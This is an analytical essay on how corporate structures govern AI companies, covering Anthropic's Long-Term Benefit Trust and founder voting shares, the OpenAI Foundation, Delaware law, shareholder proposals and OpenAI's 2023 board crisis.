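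Anthropic had such arrangements before it listed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board of seven seats. Common shareholders filled two (with Dario and Daniela Amodei), preferred investors filled one (with Yasmin Razavi) and the Long-Term Benefit Trust filled four. Under an earlier version of the charter, certain matters needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. With every seat filled, 61% meant five directors, so the trust's four directors could not approve these matters without the investors' director or a founder. The matters were listed in an unpublished agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any concerned safety.

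### Moelis and section 122(18)

Investors can also put vetoes in a stockholder agreement, a contract between the company and particular shareholders. These agreements are easier to write and keep private than charter provisions. In February 2024, Delaware judge J. Travis Laster cast doubt on many of them in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*.

Before going public in 2014, the investment bank Moelis agreed to get prior approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of action, including issuing shares, taking on debt and hiring or firing senior officers. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company unless the charter provides otherwise. Laster held that the agreement broke this rule by leaving the directors too little to decide. He added that the company could have put most of the same vetoes in its charter.

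Delaware's legislature responded within months. Section 122(18) of its corporation law, in force since August 2024, lets a company promise current or prospective shareholders that it won't take specified actions, or won't take them without someone's consent. The company must get something in return, though the board decides how much is enough. More than fifty law professors opposed the change, mainly because it lets a board sign away powers that shareholders elected it to use. In January 2026 the state's supreme court reversed Laster's ruling because the pension fund had sued too late.

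The veto in *Moelis* belonged to an insider, and founders will probably remain the main users of section 122(18). But the statute allows the consent to come from any "persons or bodies", so a company can give an outsider the same kind of veto.

### A veto over one safety decision

Suppose a foundation buys a small stake in Halden. In return, Halden promises that if a model exceeds a stated danger threshold in testing, it will not release the model until an outside evaluator has had it for eight weeks and consented in writing. Section 122(18) appears to permit this agreement. The foundation does not need a board seat or a large stake, and the evaluator does not need to own shares.

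The contract has a serious weakness because a company can't be held to a term that conflicts with its charter. If Halden's founder controls the board and most of the votes, the founder can amend the charter so that the board alone decides on releases. A veto in the charter is safer. Halden could create a class with a single share, give that share to the foundation, and require the foundation's consent both for the release and for any change to the veto, "by merger, consolidation or otherwise."

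The United States government has a share like this in U.S. Steel. It obtained the share in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays nothing but gives the president a veto over specified decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or closing certain plants early. That September, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The administration objected, reportedly threatening to use the share, and the company reversed its decision within weeks, faster than most lawsuits are resolved.

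Granite City was an easy case in one respect, because everybody can see a steel plant shut down. At an AI company, insiders run the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and they can design those tests to be lenient. The contract would have to specify the tests or let the evaluator choose them. It would also have to cover Halden's internal use of the model, which can be dangerous before any release.

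The foundation might also misuse its veto, for example by demanding money for its consent, so a holder with no financial interest in the company is better. Even then, someone has to persuade Halden to agree. Investors have the most bargaining power just before a funding round or a listing, but they have seldom used it to improve safety.

### Anthropic's votes after listing

Anthropic's listing removed the investors' reserved board seat. The founders and the trust now elect all the directors, and the trust elects the majority through its Class T share. Class E shares, which are for employees, carry votes on only a few matters. Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power, according to The Information. They had a reason to agree, since a listing would let them sell their shares.

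Before this, the founders had no extra votes. Amodei held only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Listing therefore moved power from outside investors to the founders.

The seven founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC, which votes it as a majority of them decides. Any four of them can therefore settle a general shareholder vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

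If no majority of the founders can agree, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions of the Class A vote. Suppose 70% of Class A votes favor a proposal and every share votes:

| What the founders do | Votes in favor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four or more support it | 85.0% | Passes |
| Four or more oppose it | 34.9% | Fails |
| No majority either way | 70.0% | Passes |

If the founders oppose a proposal, it can get only 49.9% of the vote, even if every Class A share were voted in favor. Public shareholders decide the outcome only when the founders are deadlocked. Even then, the founders have some influence because they own more than a tenth of the Class A shares.

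While there are seven founders, they can tie only if someone abstains. Once one leaves, they can tie even if everyone votes. Lichtenberg reports that Class F disappears after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, two of the last three founders could cast the 50.1%. The share has no expiry date, so it would last thirty years if three founders stayed that long.

Class F shares let the founders block a merger or charter change on their own, but not force one through, because under Delaware law the board normally has to propose it first. The law also gives a class of shares its own vote on some changes that would specifically harm that class's rights. Class N holders, who otherwise have no vote, could use this protection if Anthropic tried to reduce their claim on its money.

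### Control at Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic's founders have less power than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta or Elon Musk has at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes, according to Benzinga. The fullest account of Musk's powers is the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter of protest to SpaceX on behalf of pension funds and other large investors. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the offering. His Class B shares also elect 51% of the directors as long as any of those shares exist, and only Class B holders can remove him.

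| | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the general vote | Seven founders, by majority | Mark Zuckerberg | Elon Musk |
| Share of the votes | 50.1% | About 60% | 85.1% before listing |
| Source of control | One share with a fixed percentage | Ten-vote shares | Ten-vote shares, plus a right to elect 51% of directors |
| Directors the controller can elect | A minority | All | All |
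| When control ends | When fewer than three founders remain for 90 days | No fixed date | No fixed date; Class B shares convert when transferred |

The most important difference for safety is who elects the board. Musk can replace every SpaceX director who objects to a launch. Anthropic's founders can't remove objecting directors through Class F, but they may be able to override the trust with the employees' help.

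### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders in a listed company can also put questions to a vote themselves. Under SEC rules, someone who has held at least $2,000 of stock for at least three years can ask the company to print a proposal on its ballot. Nearly all such proposals are requests, which the board may ignore even if they pass. Shareholders can also write binding bylaws, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008) that they can't use this power to dictate business decisions. A bylaw could require the board to hear from an outside evaluator before a release, but probably couldn't require eight weeks of testing.

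Shareholder proposals on AI have a poor record. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* counted eight of them on the 2026 ballots of Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. The one at IBM won 2.4% of the vote. At Meta, a proposal for oversight of how the company uses data in AI won 10.2%, according to *Meta AGM Results*, and one linking executive pay to child safety won 3.4%. All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet also failed.

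Founders' votes defeat shareholder proposals about voting rights. At Alphabet, a plan for one vote per share received 31% support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have received 96% without the ten-vote shares. A similar plan at Meta received 26.5%.

The AI proposals, by contrast, had little support even among outside shareholders. Barchart reports that holders of about 92% of Meta's voting power took part in its meeting. If Zuckerberg has 60% of all the votes, he cast about 65% of those counted, and everyone else cast 35%. The voting-rights plan would then have won roughly three-quarters of the outside vote, but the AI data oversight proposal only about 29%, so it would have failed even if Zuckerberg had not voted. Support was lower still at IBM, which has no controlling founder.

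Outside shareholders have sometimes been more supportive. In 2024 a proposal for a report on the use of AI won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, both of which have one vote per share. Vote counts also understate what proposals achieve, because companies sometimes agree to a request so that its sponsor will withdraw it. But a proposal to delay a profitable product would presumably win less support than the 2024 requests for reports, which cost shareholders almost nothing.

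Getting onto the ballot has also become harder. Companies that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. The staff largely stopped giving their view for the 2026 season, and proposal submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Amazon, for example, asked to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still reached a vote. In 2026 it sought to exclude seven, and none reached a vote (Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*).

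SpaceX planned much tougher rules under a new Texas law. According to the Council of Institutional Investors, a shareholder would need to hold at least 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Since Musk has far more than a third of the votes, nobody could meet the 67% requirement without soliciting him.

### How a vote can remove a mission

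A public benefit corporation can give up that status if its board proposes the change and shareholders approve it. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the voting shares, but in 2020 it lowered the requirement to a simple majority, the same as for most charter amendments. A company can set a higher bar in its own charter.

Under the default rule, Anthropic's board and founders could together drop the company's public benefit status, whatever the other shareholders wanted. The founders could also block the change even if the directors and every public shareholder wanted it. So Class F protects the mission as long as four of the seven founders want to keep it.

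xAI had nothing comparable. It had dropped its public benefit status by May 2024, but the public learned of this only in August 2025, when CNBC found it in state records. By then Musk had spent more than a year in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning its own mission. No hostile investor forced the change on xAI, which Musk controlled. In a private company, a vote can end a public commitment without the public hearing that there was a vote.

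Moving to another state can have a similar effect. Since 2022 a Delaware company has been able to convert into a Nevada or Texas one with the approval of its board and a majority of its voting shares. It adopts a new charter when it converts, and can leave out any public purpose that was in the old one. Even if it keeps the purpose, its directors may face less liability for breaking their duties. Nevada, for example, generally makes directors personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

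Shareholders rarely stop these moves. Nearly all the proposals to change state of incorporation in the first half of 2026 passed, including those at Exxon Mobil and Dell, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). The firm expects that, for now, moves to Texas will stay limited to companies with ties to the state or high insider ownership. Delaware's courts have done little to stop such moves either. In 2025 the state's supreme court applied the deferential business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, even though the controlling shareholder had supplied the winning votes.

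A safety-minded investor in a private company should therefore ask for a veto over dropping public benefit status, over mergers and over moves to another state. If the veto doesn't cover all three, insiders can use whichever route it leaves open.

### Does founder control pay?

Unequal voting rights have a better financial record at young companies than at old ones. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg, again using Jay Ritter's data, compares technology listings from 1980 onward. In the three years after going public, companies with several share classes outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, and companies with only one class lagged by 2.4 points.

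Founders whose companies look most promising can insist on keeping control, so the extra votes may not have caused the extra returns. The advantage also seems to fade. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that companies with unequal votes start out with higher valuations than similar companies but lose that premium about six to nine years after listing. *Voting on Voting Rights* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, finds the same pattern in the wider literature.

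The gap between votes and ownership, which is already large at Anthropic, seems to cause some of the harm. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that as the gap widens, chief executives receive more pay and companies make worse acquisitions.

This is why the Council of Institutional Investors wants unequal voting rights to end seven years after a company lists, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. For Anthropic, that deadline would be November 2033. However, all this research measures value to shareholders, and a company can be an excellent investment while endangering everybody else.

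### Protection from investors, or from everyone

Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." This argument has some merit, because in the earlier testing example, shareholders who cared only about money would vote for directors who opposed the two-month delay. The weak support for AI proposals at Meta and IBM suggests that real shareholders would not be much more patient.

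The trust already elects most of Anthropic's directors, so public shareholders couldn't have replaced the board even without Class F. Class F adds power over charter changes, mergers and whether the trust continues. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left.

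Open MIC, which campaigns for accountability at technology companies, argues in its *Investor Brief* (2026) that AI is too important to leave to a few "founder kings." It points to social media companies, where it thinks protection from investors let founders ignore the harm their products did. Outside shareholders might not have prevented that harm, since much of it was profitable, but they could have removed a founder who was both harming the public and wasting their money.

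xAI is the more worrying precedent. Musk had warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and he had all the control a founder could want. The company dropped its public benefit status anyway. Control lets founders keep a promise that investors dislike, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep it. Nor does it protect them from pressure by employees and suppliers.

A narrower founders' share could offer most of the protection with fewer drawbacks. Its only special voting right could be a veto over ending public benefit status, abolishing the trust, merging or moving to another state. Public shareholders could then elect the directors that the trust doesn't choose, and vote out a chief executive who rented the company an overpriced data center.

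## Directors chosen by a trust or a foundation

Directors tend to listen to whoever can remove them. At an ordinary company, that means the shareholders, who may vote them out over a costly delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to change this by having a separate body with a public mission choose directors. A director who delays a profitable model for a good reason should then be able to stay on the board.

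Foundations controlled companies before AI companies existed. In Denmark, for example, they control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg through shares with extra votes. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies with owners like these borrow less, keep their managers longer and survive longer than other companies. This suggests that foundations are patient owners, but it doesn't show that they act in the public's interest. A foundation that lives on dividends has its own reasons to want profits.

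### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the current design in 2023. It said then that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public can't. The trust is supposed to be "a different kind of stockholder" that represents the public.

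The trust's power over Anthropic comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The share carries no claim on Anthropic's money and no vote on general matters.

The trust has seats for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have picked their own successors since then. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), a majority of trustees makes each appointment after notifying the board's nominating committee. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit.

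Only one of the original five trustees remains, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust. In October 2026 the other trustees were Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's arrival that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January (Anthropic, 2026) and had left by October.

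The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain actions. loops gives two examples from the charter that applied just before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice is much weaker than the veto that Halden's foundation negotiated in the earlier example, because trustees who object still have to act through the directors. The charter gave the trust a veto only over the conversion of its own Class T share into ordinary stock.

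*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's share filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Even the board's role in a launch is unclear. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says he hasn't seen any explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

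Suppose Halden had the same structure, and its trustees learned that the chief executive planned to release a model after two weeks of outside testing instead of the promised eight. The trustees couldn't order a delay, but they could urge the four directors they had elected to raise the matter, and those four could outvote the other three. If the directors refused, the trustees could start replacing them, but they would first have to find qualified people willing to serve. The new directors would owe their duties to Halden and its shareholders, not to the trust, so they would have to study the question and decide for themselves, and the model might well be released before they did.

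The trust's power is therefore most useful long before a crisis, when it can choose careful directors and make clear to them that it will support them.

### The seat that employees can contest

The trust can freely appoint and remove three of its four directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarizing TechCrunch's reporting, describes a check on the fourth, known as the designated director. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

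Employees vote through Class E shares, which have no economic value. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the co-founders don't receive any.

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they choose three directors. If those three disagree with the trust's other three, the designated director decides.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can interfere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The trust | Nobody |
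| 1 (designated director) | The trust | The nominating committee, then employees |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% | Other shareholders, if the founders are deadlocked |

Insiders directly influence whether this check is used. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. That exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust.

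Blocking a candidate might shift control even if the seat stays empty, because the trust and the founders would then have three directors each. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing had the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, a long disagreement over the designated director would leave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the deciding vote.

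Employees are arguably a good choice for this role, because they know more about the company's models than any trustee does, and many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. TechCrunch's account suggests that the arrangement formalizes the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 when they threatened to leave. A vote is probably better than a threat of mass resignation, since it concerns one director and happens before the company is in chaos.

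Employees are an odd choice to decide between commercial pressure and the public interest, because most of them own shares and they work for the executives whose plans the trust might want to stop. A trustee who wanted a very cautious designated director would have to persuade employees who could lose money if that director did the job well.

### Changing, ending and enforcing the trust

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect it. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and its trustees must pursue a stated purpose, which for Anthropic's trust is the same as the company's. English courts traditionally rejected most purpose trusts that weren't charitable because nobody could hold the trustees to account, as the attorney general can for a charity. Delaware law permits such trusts and lets the trust document name someone to enforce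 the purpose. If the document names no one, a court can appoint someone.

Meta also used a trust in 2019 to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about removing posts. The agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) describes the trust as irrevocable, but its terms were amended in June 2025 and again in December 2025.

The right to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement has belonged to the parties that the trust is supposed to restrain. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were the company's outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic itself could enforce the agreement, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees became lazy or simply did what management wanted, shareholders would have little reason to complain. Members of the public might have a very good reason, but the agreement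 as described gave them no right to sue.

In 2023, Anthropic described three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on changes with the board or with the other shareholders. The third way, a "failsafe", let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic didn't publish the percentages.

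The trust agreement became public only in October 2026, when Anthropic filed it with its share registration. According to TechCrunch, the trust will continue after the founders' special voting power ends, until 85% of ordinary shareholders' votes are cast to abolish it or the trust withdraws with the board's approval.

| | As Anthropic described it in 2023 | In the October and November 2026 filings |
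| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors the trust elects | A growing number, and a majority within four years | Four of seven, one subject to the employee check |
| New trustees | Existing trustees elect them | A majority of trustees elects them, after notifying the nominating committee |
| Ending the trust against its will | Unspecified shareholder supermajorities | 85% of ordinary shareholders' votes |
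| Role for employees | None mentioned | A vote on the designated director, if the committee refuses the trust's choice |

An 85% threshold is very hard to reach. Small investors in US companies typically vote less than a third of their shares, so if the threshold counts all shares and not just those voted, reaching it may be impossible. A single shareholder with slightly more than 15% of the votes could save the trust.

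While the founders' Class F share lasts, it makes the trust's position harder to predict. If the 85% threshold applies then and Class F counts toward it, nobody could abolish the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. They already own about a tenth of that class, so they would need roughly two-thirds of the rest. Winning those votes is possible but would be slow and very public. A founder who wanted to weaken the trust would find it much easier to fight over the designated director.

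### Is the trust too weak, or too strong?

The oldest complaint about the trust is its secrecy. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a website that monitored AI companies' safety practices, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that outsiders could not check how easily. The trust's terms were still undisclosed on October 22, 2026, when a Wall Street Journal article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later.

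Anthropic could have published it at any time in the previous three years, but did so only when it wanted to sell shares to the public. loops also asked Anthropic to release a separate voting agreement, which the trust had apparently signed and which might have limited its choice of directors. The request was reasonable, because a promise to appoint particular people could make a trust independent in name only.

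The trust now has a regular way to address the public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue annually, ends with a commentary from the trustees. A trustee who thought Anthropic was breaking its commitments could object there, although the company publishes the report.

A second complaint is that the trust has been slow to use its power. It elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed in April, giving the trust's appointees a majority of the board. But Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust had therefore had four directors in place for only a few weeks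 in its first three and a half years.

Anthropic's answer to part of this is that it planned a gradual start. In 2023 it argued that young companies work best with simple governance, and that a slow phase-in would let it correct mistakes in an experimental design. It promised the trust a board majority within four years and delivered it in about three. But a planned gradual start doesn't explain why the trust left a seat empty for five months while the company prepared the largest share sale in history. Finding a director with the right experience and no conflicts of interest takes time, but the empty seat left the trust without its majority while Anthropic was rewriting its voting rules.

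The third complaint is that the trust lacks expertise in AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation and had worked on the security risks of AI. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had a comparable background in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors it has elected aren't safety researchers either. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL.

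Anthropic's trust looks for a wider mix of skills than its critics want. Its stated areas of expertise are AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and when Fontaine joined, Anthropic stressed the growing overlap between AI and national security. This approach has some merit, because trustees choose directors and so need to be better judges of people than of models. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions in a crisis, and Narasimhan runs a company that can't sell a drug until regulators have seen the trial results.

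Even so, a board without technical experts has to rely on the company's staff or hire outside advisers to judge what a delay would achieve. The trust could fix much of this by filling the vacant director's seat and the vacant trustee's seat with people who can tell what a safety evaluation is missing.

Other critics doubt that the trustees are independent enough. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to select the first trustees. Since then the trustees have consulted Anthropic about new members. People who owe their position to a company's goodwill may be reluctant to oppose it, even if they have no money at stake. But trustees who are already famous have reputations to protect, and a resignation by Bernanke would be widely reported.

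The opposite worry is that nobody can remove foolish trustees. Unilever, the former owner of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, had accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members could do great damage to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed." Anthropic's designers had the same worry, so they added the shareholder failsafe, which Morley and colleagues described as protection for shareholders against the trustees.

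Both worries are justified, but at different times. While the founders and employees are united, they have several ways to resist the trust, and it is probably too weak to impose a costly decision on them. Once the founders' voting power ends, the trust will be the strongest force in the company. Only an 85% vote could remove it, and the trustees will still choose their own successors. Anthropic's board will also split into three groups at that point, with three-year terms, so an outsider who bought the voting shares would have to wait through more than one annual election to replace the directors whom shareholders choose. How well this arrangement works will depend on the judgment of future trustees.

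### The OpenAI Foundation's appointment power

The OpenAI Foundation has broader power because its special class of stock lets it appoint and remove every director of the for-profit company. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI confirmed this in its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The Foundation doesn't have to share the choice with founders, employees or investors.

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors used their power to remove the company's directors, they would mostly be removing themselves. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every member of the Foundation's board except one also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

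Suppose OpenAI's board approves a launch over its safety staff's objections. The Foundation is supposed to judge whether the directors put the Foundation's mission first, and to replace them if they didn't. But the people making that judgment have just voted for the launch as members of the company's board. Their legal duty is different when they meet as the Foundation, because a charity's directors must serve its mission, but they still hold the same opinions and want their earlier vote to have been right.

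Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But she considers the final agreement better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have reduced the nonprofit largely to making grants.

A shared board lets Foundation directors see the company's papers, question its executives and hear about problems early. A fully separate Foundation might have to rely on what the company chose to tell it. Anthropic's trustees face more of that difficulty than directors who sit on both boards.

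The attorneys general settled on a compromise that required the Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who didn't sit on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee. Kolter already qualified. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation met the requirement by appointing Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

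Christiano's appointment matters because he has the technical knowledge that critics say Anthropic's trust lacks. He and Kolter give the Foundation two directors who can assess a safety evaluation for themselves and don't have to defend votes they cast at the company. But they can't replace the company's board without persuading colleagues who sit on both boards, and the agreement doesn't require the Foundation to add any more outsiders.

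| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Who chooses its own members | Existing trustees | Existing Foundation directors |
| Financial interest in the company | None | About 26% after the 2025 restructuring, plus a warrant |
| Shared members with the company's board | None | Most Foundation directors in October 2025 |
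| AI safety researchers in October 2026 | None | Kolter and Christiano |

In theory, the best design would give power over every board seat, which the OpenAI Foundation has, to people as separate from the company as Anthropic's trustees are. A few of them would also need training like Kolter's or Christiano's. Neither company has offered this, presumably because insiders would give up nearly all their control over the board.

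### Independent directors, observers and golden shares

Most companies give outsiders less power. Listed companies normally need a majority of independent directors, meaning people who don't work for the company or have other significant ties to it. A director can meet this definition even if an insider can remove them. Independent directors of Meta and SpaceX keep their seats only as long as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, respectively, want them to.

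The evidence for independent directors is mixed even where no founder controls the vote. In *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover*, Michael Weisbach (1988) found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. But in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) found no sign that companies with more independent boards performed better over the long run. Independent directors seem to react when quarterly financial results are bad, but they can't react to a rare catastrophe until it happens.

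A board observer attends meetings and usually receives the directors' papers, but has no vote. Observers get their rights from a contract, which often allows the board to exclude them when it discusses legal advice or a conflict of interest. They generally don't owe the company a fiduciary duty. In *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US appeals court relied partly on these differences when it held that two observers didn't share directors' liability for a misleading share offering.

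An observer's seat can also be short-lived. Microsoft obtained one at OpenAI after Sam Altman was fired and reinstated as chief executive in November 2023, and gave it up the following July, while competition regulators were examining the two companies' relationship.

An observer who learns something alarming can complain to the board and, if the contract's confidentiality terms allow it, to whoever sent them. The role is much more useful to someone who has another power to act on what they learn. Kolter and Christiano, for example, can both observe OpenAI's board and vote at the Foundation, which can remove the board's members. A safety-minded investor in Halden could similarly ask for an observer's seat to find out about a risky launch and a charter veto to stop it.

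Golden shares give a government special rights. Britain popularized them in the 1980s, when it sold state companies but wanted to keep some control over the sensitive ones. It still has one in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. That share protects a 15% limit on foreign shareholdings and a rule that the chief executive must be British. The European Union's top court has struck down many others, including Britain's share in the airport operator BAA in 2003, because they discouraged investment from other member countries.

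Some golden shares also let the holder appoint a director. The U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives the president this power. In China, a state-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021, which gave the fund the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors.

A government has the strongest claim of any outsider to represent the public, and it can't be bought out or threatened with a mass resignation. But its interests are wider than safety. The U.S. Steel share has protected jobs in Illinois, and China's stake in ByteDance gives the state a voice in a company that decides what hundreds of millions of people watch. A government with a seat on an AI company's board could use it to delay a dangerous model, but also to speed up a military one or to influence what a chatbot tells voters about the government.

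## What happened when outside directors used their power

Outside directors rarely overrule the people who run a company, so few cases show what happens when they try. The best-documented case is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and lost most of its own members within a week. Much of the newer detail comes from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

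### OpenAI's board before the dismissal

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year and nobody replaced them. Of the six who remained, three worked for the company: Altman, board chair and company president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The outsiders could remove Altman only if an insider voted with them.

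Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people involved, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so.

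The outside directors had their own complaints. Toner said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a more serious problem for a board trying to judge whether releases are safe. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

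### The dismissal and return, day by day

On Thursday, November 16, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, as Field recounts in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

The board told Altman he was fired by video call at noon on Friday. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, got a few minutes' notice. The board's public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

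By Saturday, investors were campaigning for Altman's return. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal his company had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff. The directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

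OpenAI's executives also confronted the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty couldn't be to let the company die. One director, whom Sutskever later identified as Toner, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was defensible under charity law but terrible for the staff to hear. Toner told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview reported by Fortune (2023), that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get Altman back.

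On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. She told him what the directors were saying and that she hoped Nadella could help undo their decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and Nadella offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff.

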